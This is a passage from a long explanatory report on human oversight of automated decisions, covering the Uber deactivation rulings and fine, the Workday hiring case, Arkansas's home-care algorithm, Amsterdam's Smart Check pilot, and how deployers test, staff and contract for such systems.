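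The appeal judges considered the involvement of Uber's staff little more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, and the company had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had made those decisions.

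The ruling matters to any employer with a review team. Uber had people assigned to review these cases but lost because it couldn't show that they had done more than confirm the software's suggestions. A record of what each reviewer examined and how the driver replied would have been much better evidence than a description of the procedure.

### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority then examined Uber driver deactivations in which it found no human involvement. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated drivers whose reviews stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The fine of EUR 824,990,000 is the second-largest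 under the GDPR.

The case began in France in 2020, when the data protection authority, CNIL, received a collective complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of 171 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

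Press reports disagree about the period. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Biçer (2026) and Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) all give 2020 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board gives 2018 to 2022, as does the Reuters report in CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Board's dates are better to use because it is the official body that brings data protection authorities together and was summarising the decision itself. The later starting date may come from the year of the complaint. The authority dated its decision 17 August 2026 and confirmed it on 21 August, and the Board published its summary on 8 October.

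Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those drivers without human review, and that it ended the practices years ago. Nairametrics reports that Uber stopped its temporary fraud suspensions in this form in 2021 and its deactivations over ratings in 2022. Uber says people now review such decisions and drivers can dispute them.

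The main factual dispute is about permanent deactivation. The authority says that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Uber's reply that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton reports the company as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates drivers by automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. The wording may be imprecise, and the appeal is a better place to settle the point.

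Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it can't be the total. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, and critics could fairly ask how that relates to the harm done.

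Even a brief suspension costs a driver income from the moment the app locks her out, and a reviewer who clears her three days later doesn't restore those earnings. Human review has to come before the suspension to prevent that loss. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, requires a person to make decisions to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

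### Workday and California

The best-known US case about hiring software concerns discrimination law and who is responsible for a rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself in 2023. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so it seems unlikely that anybody had read the application.

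Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against the company to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software screens out or recommends applicants. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates.

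If the agency theory succeeds, a supplier will find it harder to answer a discrimination claim by saying that a hiring manager made the final decision. The Court of Justice reached a comparable result in SCHUFA, but it did so by asking how strongly the lender relied on the score. In both cases, it matters whether the customer's staff decide for themselves or only pass on the software's output.

California adopted a law against dismissal decisions made by AI alone on 30 September 2026. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. That bill would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and required those relying mainly on software to have a human reviewer gather and consider other relevant information.

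The requirement for other information mattered because a ban on decisions by AI "alone" may not stop a manager from signing a dismissal after seeing only the software's report.

### Reviewing one rejection and one dismissal

The interview software scored the applicant with the poor microphone at 35 percent, and the dashboard might mark her red. In a sound review, the manager writes a short list of what the job requires before opening any applications, then compares her CV and interview answers with that list before looking at the colour. When the transcript turns out to be garbled, the manager plays the recording.

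The manager looks at the score only after forming their own view of the applicant. If the two conflict, the manager tries to find out why and goes by the evidence about the applicant. A rejection needs a reason that concerns the job, such as "has never managed a budget, which this post requires", and "low fit" does not count as one. A simple test is whether the reason would make sense to someone who had never seen the score.

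Not every red application needs a four-minute review. If a driving job requires a licence and an applicant has none, a manager can confirm that in seconds. The longer reviews are for people whose low score has no obvious explanation. The employer should also compare rejection rates between groups and have someone reassess a random sample of red applications without seeing the scores.

Dismissal calls for more oversight, because the worker has more to lose and can usually answer the accusation. For example, software might flag a driver for fraud because 14 of her last 600 trips were much longer than the suggested route. A reviewer who checks those trips might find that roadworks had closed the normal route on nine of them and passengers had asked for an extra stop on three, leaving two unexplained. A reviewer who knows the city would probably find these explanations quickly, but not from a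 fraud score alone.

Before deciding, the reviewer tells the driver which two trips are in question and what the evidence is, and gives her time to reply. The person who will make the decision should talk to her. The reviewer also needs some reason to think she meant to inflate the fare, because she may have just taken a wrong turn. If two odd trips in 600 are normal for drivers in that area, the reviewer should probably drop the accusation.

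The company may want to block the driver's account while it investigates, for example if a passenger has reported an assault. A person should make that decision too and set a date for ending the suspension. If the accusation is not upheld, the company should pay the driver for the work she lost and delete the fraud flag, or it may count against her in the software's later decisions.

If the reviewer decides to dismiss the driver, the decision should carry the name of someone who can explain it. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The driver should get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.

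Low ratings need a different kind of check, because they may be recorded accurately and still be unfair. A driver with 18 five-star ratings and 2 one-star ratings has an average of 4.6. If the company removes drivers below 4.7, those two low ratings are enough to remove her. The reviewer should read what the two passengers wrote, ask the driver what happened, and consider whether they were complaining about her driving or about the traffic, the price or her accent.

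## What must the people who design and build the system know?

Developers decide much of what a reviewer can correct before she opens a file. In Poland, a counsellor could move a homeless man to another profile but couldn't add homelessness to the program's list of reasons. The table lists six choices developers make before launch, the skill each requires, and the error that tends to follow when nobody on the team has that skill.

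| Choice | Skill | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the task suits software | Knowing how staff do the task now and what evidence they use | Software decides questions that turn on facts no database holds |
| What the model predicts | Telling what one wants to know from what one has data on | The model predicts the wrong thing accurately |
| How a legal rule becomes code | Reading both law and code | The same wrongful result in every similar case |
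| Which groups to test | Statistics, and knowing who uses the service | One group fares badly and nobody notices |
| What the reviewer sees | Interface design and the psychology of attention | Reviewers approve errors they had no means of spotting |
| When the system hands a case to a person | Measuring how far to trust the system's confidence | A confident answer in a case the system can't handle |

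A model can predict the wrong thing without the error showing in any single case. The US company Optum built a tool to find the patients with the most complex medical needs, who would benefit most from extra care. The tool used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. But less money is spent on chronically sick Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have had less access to care, so the tool underrated their needs. A reviewer who compared one patient's score with that patient's bills would have found nothing wrong. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports researchers' estimate that removing this bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5.

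Errors in turning law into code are easier to find, provided somebody checks for them. In the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which then denied pregnant women Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, describes the case. One precaution that takes little effort is to have a benefits lawyer write a few dozen test cases with correct answers, and have the developers run them before launch. These should include awkward cases, such as a woman who becomes pregnant halfway through a claim. The lawyer also has to check that the rule itself is lawful, since the calculation used in Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been unlawful even if it was coded accurately.

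### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people on Medicaid so they can stay at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving, received 56 hours a week based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

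In January 2016 the state replaced the nurse's judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked a standard set of questions, such as whether the person needed help using the bathroom, and the algorithm calculated the hours from the answers. *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people facing an assessment, lists some of the answers that mattered, including ventilator use, pressure sores, diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and diabetes, and needing help turning over in bed. "Eating" meant getting food into the mouth, not cooking it.

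Almost half of the people on the programme lost hours of care. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyer, puts the number at about 4,000 of 8,000 and describes cuts of 20 to 50 percent for people with conditions such as quadriplegia. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that care for Ethel Jacobs, a bed-ridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, fell from 46 to 35 hours a week.

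Some of these cuts were mistakes. During the lawsuit, the recipients' side discovered that the company implementing the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy. According to The Markup, this reduced hours for hundreds of people.

The developers could have found the problem before launch with a simple test. They could have invented pairs of recipients who differed only in whether they had cerebral palsy, and asked an experienced nurse how many extra hours the diagnosis should bring. If the algorithm gave both recipients the same hours, somebody would have had to explain why. The test requires both a nurse to supply the expected answer and a programmer to trace the actual one.

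Nobody at the agency seems to have been able to do the programmer's part. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, says the state had no one on staff who could explain the algorithm and had not projected the cuts, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). He was the state's opponent, but the missing projection alone suggests that the agency lacked this skill. The state could have run the algorithm on a few hundred existing recipients and compared the results with the nurses' awards, which would have shown that about half the recipients stood to lose hours.

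Arkansas said that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that many people gained hours under the new one. Recipients replied that the state couldn't produce figures on either increases or decreases in hours.

Arkansas also had access to expert advice. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, recommends that states let existing recipients keep their hours or adjust them gradually, and give staff some discretion to change the results. He says Arkansas didn't listen, and calls what it did "really stupid". Because assessors lacked that discretion, their knowledge was of little use to a recipient whose result was obviously wrong. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that in 2018 a federal official even told the state it couldn't let nurses use discretion in allocating hours.

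Fries doesn't think the algorithm's complexity is a problem in itself. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told the reporter. But people accept a washing machine they don't understand because they can see whether the clothes are clean and can call a mechanic if they aren't. In Idaho, where a similar home-care formula cut some people's funds by up to 42 percent, the state called the formula a trade secret. The officials who heard appeals didn't understand it either, and a lawyer for the recipients says they thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results.

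Recipients in Arkansas won a federal ruling in 2016 that the state hadn't properly informed them of the change, and in May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the public had received too little notice of it, according to the Associated Press (2018). The state moved to a new system in 2019. De Liban says the new system's eligibility assessment removed about 30 percent of the people who had previously qualified.

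The coding errors affected hundreds of people, but about 4,000 people lost hours of care, so most of the cuts apparently came from the algorithm working as intended. Upturn's *Calculated Need* describes home-care algorithms in general as "political and budgetary tools". If a state wants to spend less, better programmers will prevent the cuts caused by coding errors, but not the ones the state intended.

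### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had most of what Arkansas lacked. In 2019 a team of data scientists and fraud investigators began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers screened applications by hand and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators and catch more of the applications with real errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

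The team chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, along with stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model scored each application and flagged those above 0.56.

The city also planned several layers of review. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and written instructions on automation bias.

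The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes people on benefits, did not. The team dropped some variables, including age, because of the council's feedback. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

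#### Testing for bias

Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
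| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by that measure, because more of them faced a needless investigation. It was biased against Dutch people by the measure in the middle row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

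Technical skill can't remove this conflict. If the team had kept flagging 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants but cut the share wrongly flagged to 13.70 percent, the same as among Dutch applicants, then 26 percent of flags on non-Dutch people would have been wrong, compared with 40 percent of flags on Dutch people. Unless a model flags both groups equally often, it can't equalise both the share of applicants wrongly flagged and the share of flags that are wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalise the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible but political, and the city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

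The team then adjusted the training data. It gave more weight to past applicants with a Western nationality who had needed investigating and to those without one who had not, and less weight to the rest. This removed most of the gap between nationalities. But Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

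The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

#### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications (from April to July according to the official register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men.

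The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases in its training data had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this problem, and an experienced team could have anticipated it.

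The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose that, among 1,600 applicants, the model wrongly flagged 122 of the 800 women and 100 of the 800 men. It would have wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often, but a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The actual odds depend on how many people the model flagged.

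It's also unclear what the city could compare the results with. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register fits the second account better, because it describes employees checking the model's flags rather than screening applications independently. If the second account is right, the city couldn't tell whether caseworkers would also have flagged more women in those months.

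Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted to keep testing for about a year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Because of its skill, the team still found the first bias without putting any applicant at risk, and gave Groot Wassink the figures he needed to decide to stop the project after a few months. In Arkansas, by contrast, recipients had to go to court to find out what was wrong with the system.

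But the team couldn't get reliable labels from old investigations, because staff had disagreed about what made an application worth investigating and may have been harder on some groups. The team also couldn't test every combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. The Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, and no test could resolve that objection. Dropping the model didn't fully solve the problem either, because applications went back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

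### Design questions for recruitment software

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn this duty and the Act's other technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The team of researchers and bank staff wrote them for companies that build recruitment software on another firm's large language model, a program that reads and generates text.

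One question is whether more than one person reviews each case and what happens when they disagree. The second part matters more than it may seem. Take the invented agency with 10,000 proposed decisions, 500 of them wrong, whose reviewers each correct 40 percent of the errors and wrongly override 2 percent of the correct outputs. If the reviewers judge independently, the results are:

| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
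|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Either of two can override | 320 | 376 | 556 |
| Both of two must agree | 80 | 4 | 424 |
| A third settles disagreements | 176 | 11 | 335 |

Letting either reviewer override the system leaves more wrong decisions than using no reviewers at all. Adding a third reviewer gives the best result. That reviewer would see only about 600 of the 10,000 cases, but the agency would still have to pay for the second reviewer in every case. Real reviewers often miss the same errors because they look at the same screen, so the actual gain would be smaller.

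Punzi and colleagues also ask how recruiters learn that the difference between two candidates' scores isn't statistically significant. A ranked list hides this because it puts one candidate fourth and the other fifth even if their scores are 71 and 70. The developer could show such candidates as tied. If the software displays a confidence level, the developer has to check that outputs marked "80 percent confident" are right about 80 percent of the time. The toolkit also warns that a language model's own explanation of a score may be unreliable.

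The developer must also decide when the software should give no score. Punzi and colleagues suggest withholding a score when the software's confidence is low or the application is unlike those used to test it. The applicant with the bad microphone would then reach the hiring manager with no score instead of a misleading 35 percent. But the employer has to plan for the time the manager needs for each such case.

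Some developers won't be able to answer all the questions. The Act entitles a company that builds on another firm's model to fairly general documentation, and only regulators get the detailed version. The company can still test the model from outside, for example by changing one fact on a CV and seeing whether the score changes. Such a test may show that the model lowers the score for a career break, but not why.

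The toolkit lists questions for developers to ask, but they have to find good answers themselves. Its creators have not yet measured whether reviewers catch errors more often in systems built by companies that use it.

### Making reviewers think first

A developer can also design the screen so that reviewers form their own view before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Participants using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

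If a first judgement adds two minutes to each of 10,000 cases, the agency needs another 333 hours of staff time, or about 48 seven-hour days. The agency could require a first judgement only for decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, such as stopping somebody's benefit.

Staff who dislike a screen will look for ways around it, such as entering "refuse" every time to reach the recommendation. Developers therefore need to know how reviewers experience the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check 82 AI-graded student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades.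 They also wanted a clear role and the chance to discuss cases with colleagues.

These workshops were small, and they explored what reviewers want, which may not be what catches most errors. Borderline cases, for example, are more interesting to review, and a small mistake in one can change the result. But the people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas weren't borderline cases. The algorithm calculated their hours the same way as everyone else's, and a screen that sent reviewers only borderline cases would have missed them.

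## What must the people who buy, configure and run the system know?

Many agencies and employers buy software that another company designed, so they have little say in most of the choices above. But they still decide whether the system suits their own claimants or applicants, how many cases it flags, and how long a reviewer gets for each one. The table lists the deployer's eight main tasks. The vendor is the company that sells the system and is often also its developer.

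| Task | Skill | What a contract can require of the vendor | What the deployer has to do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the vendor's claims | Asking how, and on whom, the vendor measured a figure | Hand over test methods and results | Judge whether they apply to its own cases |
| Testing on local data | Sampling, and establishing the right answer for each case | Run the system on the test cases | Choose the cases and keep the answers secret |
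| Setting thresholds | Weighing missed errors against needless reviews | Show how many cases each threshold flags | Decide which balance is acceptable |
| Staffing the review | Measuring how long a sound review takes | Supply reviewers, in some cases | Pay for enough hours and check the quality |
| Recording overrides | Knowing which records will later explain a decision | Build the log | Get reviewers to enter their real reasons |
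| Noticing changes | Telling a real change from chance | Announce updates and report performance | Check performance independently |
| Handling complaints | Recognising a system fault behind one complaint | Investigate and fix faults | Answer the person and correct the decision |
| Stopping the system | Knowing how to do the work without it | Switch it off and return the data | Decide when to stop, and keep a fallback |

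### Checking a vendor's claims

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs bought software to help assess veterans' benefit claims, its officials struggled to set good criteria for choosing between vendors because they had too little technical expertise, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies for the report.

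Buyers without that expertise can easily misread a vendor's accurate statistics. For example, suppose a model finds half of all claims containing an error and wrongly flags one correct claim in 12. At the vendor's previous customer, 8,000 of 50,000 claims contained an error. The model flagged 4,000 of them along with 3,500 correct claims, so the vendor can truthfully advertise that more than half of its flags are right. At the new agency, only 2,000 of the 50,000 claims it receives each year contain an error. The same model flags 1,000 of them along with 4,000 correct claims, so only one flag in five is right. The model is as good as before, but there are fewer errors to find. A buyer therefore has to ask how common errors were in the earlier customer's claims and know how common they are in its own.

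The agency can learn more by testing the model on those claims. White House guidance, which GAO summarises, says agencies should test with data the vendor can't access and that closely resembles what the system will process in use. If the vendor has seen the test cases, it can tune the model to them. The agency also needs the correct answer for each test case. Old investigations are a poor source of these answers, as Amsterdam found, so experienced staff should decide a random sample of cases afresh.

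That sample has to include claims the model did not flag, or the agency won't learn what the model misses. If staff checked 500 of the new agency's 45,000 unflagged claims, they would find about 11 errors. The agency could then infer only that the model misses between 500 and 1,750 errors a year. Even that wide range would disprove a vendor's promise that the model would find 90 percent of errors.

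Agencies can also try several products before they commit. Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse satellite and aerial images, gave fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested what they delivered before making larger purchases.

### How many reviewers, and how many flags?

The new agency's 5,000 flags lead to 5,000 reviews, of which 1,000 find an error. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, or 56 weeks for one reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on them. A reviewer works perhaps 44 weeks a year after holidays and illness, so the agency needs about 1.3 reviewers to keep up.

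The 20 minutes should come from timing real reviews, because untested estimates can leave an agency short of staff. *Government workforce planning* (2026), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office (NAO), reports that the prison and probation service for England and Wales underestimated the staff it needed to manage offenders' sentences by about 34 percent, or 5,400 full-time posts. The service later had to re-examine its assumptions about how long each activity takes. The NAO also criticised a plan for assuming, too optimistically in its view, that police recruits would be 50 percent effective in their first year. If new benefits reviewers worked at half speed for a year, the agency would need 2.5 of them.

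Now suppose the agency pays for only half the hours but still wants every flagged claim reviewed. Each review then gets 10 minutes. The time for examining the evidence falls by more than half, because some tasks take the same time however rushed the reviewer is. If opening the file and writing up the decision take 6 minutes, the reviewer has 4 minutes to examine the evidence instead of 14. Four minutes may be enough to compare two figures, but not to phone the claimant.

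If the reviewers insist on spending 20 minutes on each case, they finish 2,500 reviews in a year and leave another 2,500 people waiting, about 2,000 of whom have correct claims. The wait does the most harm if the agency withholds payment until the review is done.

The agency could instead raise the threshold, the score above which the model flags a claim. The table gives invented results for three thresholds, assuming that reviewers with 20 minutes find every error in the claims they review.

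| Threshold | Claims flagged | Errors found | Correct claims reviewed | Review hours | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 1,400 | 8,600 | 3,333 | 600 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,667 | 1,000 |
| High | 2,500 | 700 | 1,800 | 833 | 1,300 |

With half the staff, reviewers can still spend 20 minutes on each claim if the agency chooses the high threshold, and they find 700 errors. If the agency keeps the middle threshold and gives them 10 minutes per claim, they find more than 700 only if they still catch over 70 percent of the errors in the flagged claims. The middle threshold also puts another 2,200 people with correct claims through a review, and a hurried reviewer may wrongly cut some of their payments. Raising the threshold seems better unless the agency has evidence that short reviews work.

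Moving from the middle to the low threshold doubles the workload but finds only 400 more errors, because the model has already flagged the cases most likely to contain errors. Finding each additional error takes more than four hours of review. The agency can compare the cost of that time with the value of an average error, but it should also count the 4,600 additional people whose cases it reviews without finding an error. Missing errors can also hurt claimants, because some errors are underpayments.

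A vendor can produce this table, but it has no authority to decide how many needless reviews are acceptable. That decision belongs to someone who is responsible for the benefit as a whole. If nobody makes it, the agency ends up with the vendor's default threshold.

The workload can also change after launch. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that members of the public who use AI may send agencies many more submissions. If claims rose by a fifth and the model flagged the same share, the agency would need another 333 hours of review. Employers have a similar problem when applicants use AI to apply for more jobs.

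All 17 main UK government departments plan savings from workforce changes between 2026 and 2029, and most expect some of those savings to come from greater use of digital and AI tools. The National Audit Office cautions in its guide that speeding up single steps doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process, especially when the work needs approvals or human judgement. An accurate estimate of the savings would subtract the 1,670 hours of review.

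### Keeping records and noticing changes

A useful record of a review includes what the system displayed, the model version and threshold that produced it, and what the reviewer decided and why. The reasons should distinguish between types of fault. For example, "the wage record belongs to someone else" points to bad data, while "the wages are right but the law doesn't count them" points to a badly coded rule. If reviewers can only select "disagree with system", the agency will know that something went wrong but not what to fix.

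Someone then has to know which changes in the figures matter. The invented agency gets about 400 flags a month, of which 80 are normally right. A month with 72 is not unusual. A month with 60 would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so it deserves an explanation. The vendor may have updated the model, the agency may have changed its claim form, or different people may be applying. Or the model may be as good as before, and overworked reviewers may be finding fewer of the errors. To tell these apart, the agency could have experienced staff recheck some of the claims that the reviewers passed as correct.

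Officials call a gradual loss of reliability "model drift". The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the US government, repeats the same tests on leading AI models over time. This helps it detect drift and judge whether a new version is worth its higher price.

When an employee notices a problem with a system but doesn't record it, colleagues may never learn of it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial photographs. Its staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing between types of home, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down. FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out that colleagues elsewhere in the country might use the same contract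 without knowing about these problems. By February 2026, FEMA had retired the system.

### Complaints and the decision to stop

The person who handles complaints needs to know which decisions involved software. Say five people complain in one month that the agency counted a loan from a relative as income. If staff log the complaints as separate payment queries and correct each one, the software will make the same mistake next month. Someone who recognises the common cause can ask for a search of all recent refusals that were based on similar deposits, including those of people who never complained.

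That person must also be able to reach someone with the power to stop the system. The NAO's guide suggests asking how an organisation will use evidence to decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, and warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. People can agree more easily on the conditions for stopping before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. The invented agency might decide to suspend the model if fewer than 50 of 400 flags are right in two consecutive months, or if it wrongly flags one group twice as often as another.

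The agency should also know what it would lose by switching off the model. If it reviewed 5,000 claims at random instead, it would find about 200 errors a year rather than 1,000. Managers can then weigh the loss of 800 corrections a year against the harm the model is doing. They also need a written procedure for selecting claims without the model, and staff who can follow it the next morning.

In January 2023, the VA retired software it had tried for searching veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It did so before full use, because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the additional cost. The decision was probably sound, but officials didn't record what they had learned, even though the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

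### What belongs in the contract

FEMA was short of time when it bought another tool, which helped communities write plans for reducing disaster risks, so it used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. Under that contract, it could not make the vendor test the tool after the purchase. FEMA also hadn't obtained the rights it needed to share the damage model's results with state and federal partners. A benefits agency that lacked such rights might be unable to show a claimant or a court how the software reached its result, as happened with Idaho's secret formula.

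For oversight to work, a benefits agency would want the contract to include at least:

- test results on the agency's own cases, before launch and at regular intervals afterwards
- notice of every update, with time to test it first
- access to the logs, and permission to show them to auditors, courts and the people affected
- deadlines for correcting faults
- help with switching the system off and moving the data elsewhere.

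Vague contract terms are hard to enforce. Maven's officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the early contracts didn't define what the vendors had to deliver. They are now adding performance requirements to later contracts.

Even with a good contract, the deployer is still responsible for the items in the last column of the first table. A vendor can promise to log overrides, but it cannot authorize a caseworker to make them. If an agency pays a company to supply the reviewers, as Medicare does in its WISeR trial, it needs its own staff to check their decisions. The vendor may have to pay compensation for a fault, but the claimant still needs the agency to restore her benefit. Deployers also have their own legal duties.

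Sometimes the contract has no AI terms because nobody set out to buy AI. The General Services Administration got a chatbot as an added feature of software for tracking building maintenance. The National Audit Office says suppliers now routinely build AI into ordinary software, where users may not notice it. An employer could likewise discover that its recruitment software has started ranking applicants after an update. Somebody has to keep a list of such features and switch off any the employer hasn't tested.

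### Shortages of skills in government

Seven in ten UK government bodies told the National Audit Office in 2024 that a lack of skills was holding back their use of AI, according to Personnel Today. About a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals were contractors, agency workers or temporary staff, who may take their knowledge of a system with them when they leave.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, found similar problems a year later in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025) reports that around half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and that 70 percent of departments struggled to recruit and keep people with AI skills. Another of the committee's reports that year, on purchasing, called for all 6,000 of the government's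 commercial staff to learn to work closely with digital specialists, according to Computer Weekly.

The government wants digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10 percent of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5 percent now. In a civil service of 555,000, that would mean an increase from about 28,000 specialists to more than 55,000. In July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted to the committee that it has no clear forecasts of the demand for AI skills. It also can't make departments hire anyone. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) quotes the department as saying that some departments may keep relying on temporary staff even when they have the money for permanent ones.

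Creating more digital job titles may not make the workforce more skilled. In Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process says Whitehall's AI boss*, the government's AI chief says its AI incubator gives candidates a four-hour coding test, while the civil service still fills technical jobs through interviews about past behaviour. She asks whether Google would hire the people in the planned digital roles.

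That standard suits people who build models, but it is a poor fit for much of the work in this section. Working out how many reviewers 5,000 flags require takes arithmetic and knowledge of claims, and a team leader in a benefits office may be better at it than a software engineer. Such team leaders mostly belong to the operational delivery profession, the 290,000 civil servants who serve the public or support those who do. The committee wants the government to help them adapt to AI, according to WiredGov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025). The National Audit Office expects them to need more skill in judgement and oversight as software takes over routine tasks, but says departments typically know little about their staff's skills. None of these reports measures how many agencies can choose a threshold or staff a review properly, so the figures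 on digital specialists are only indirect evidence of how well agencies oversee their systems.

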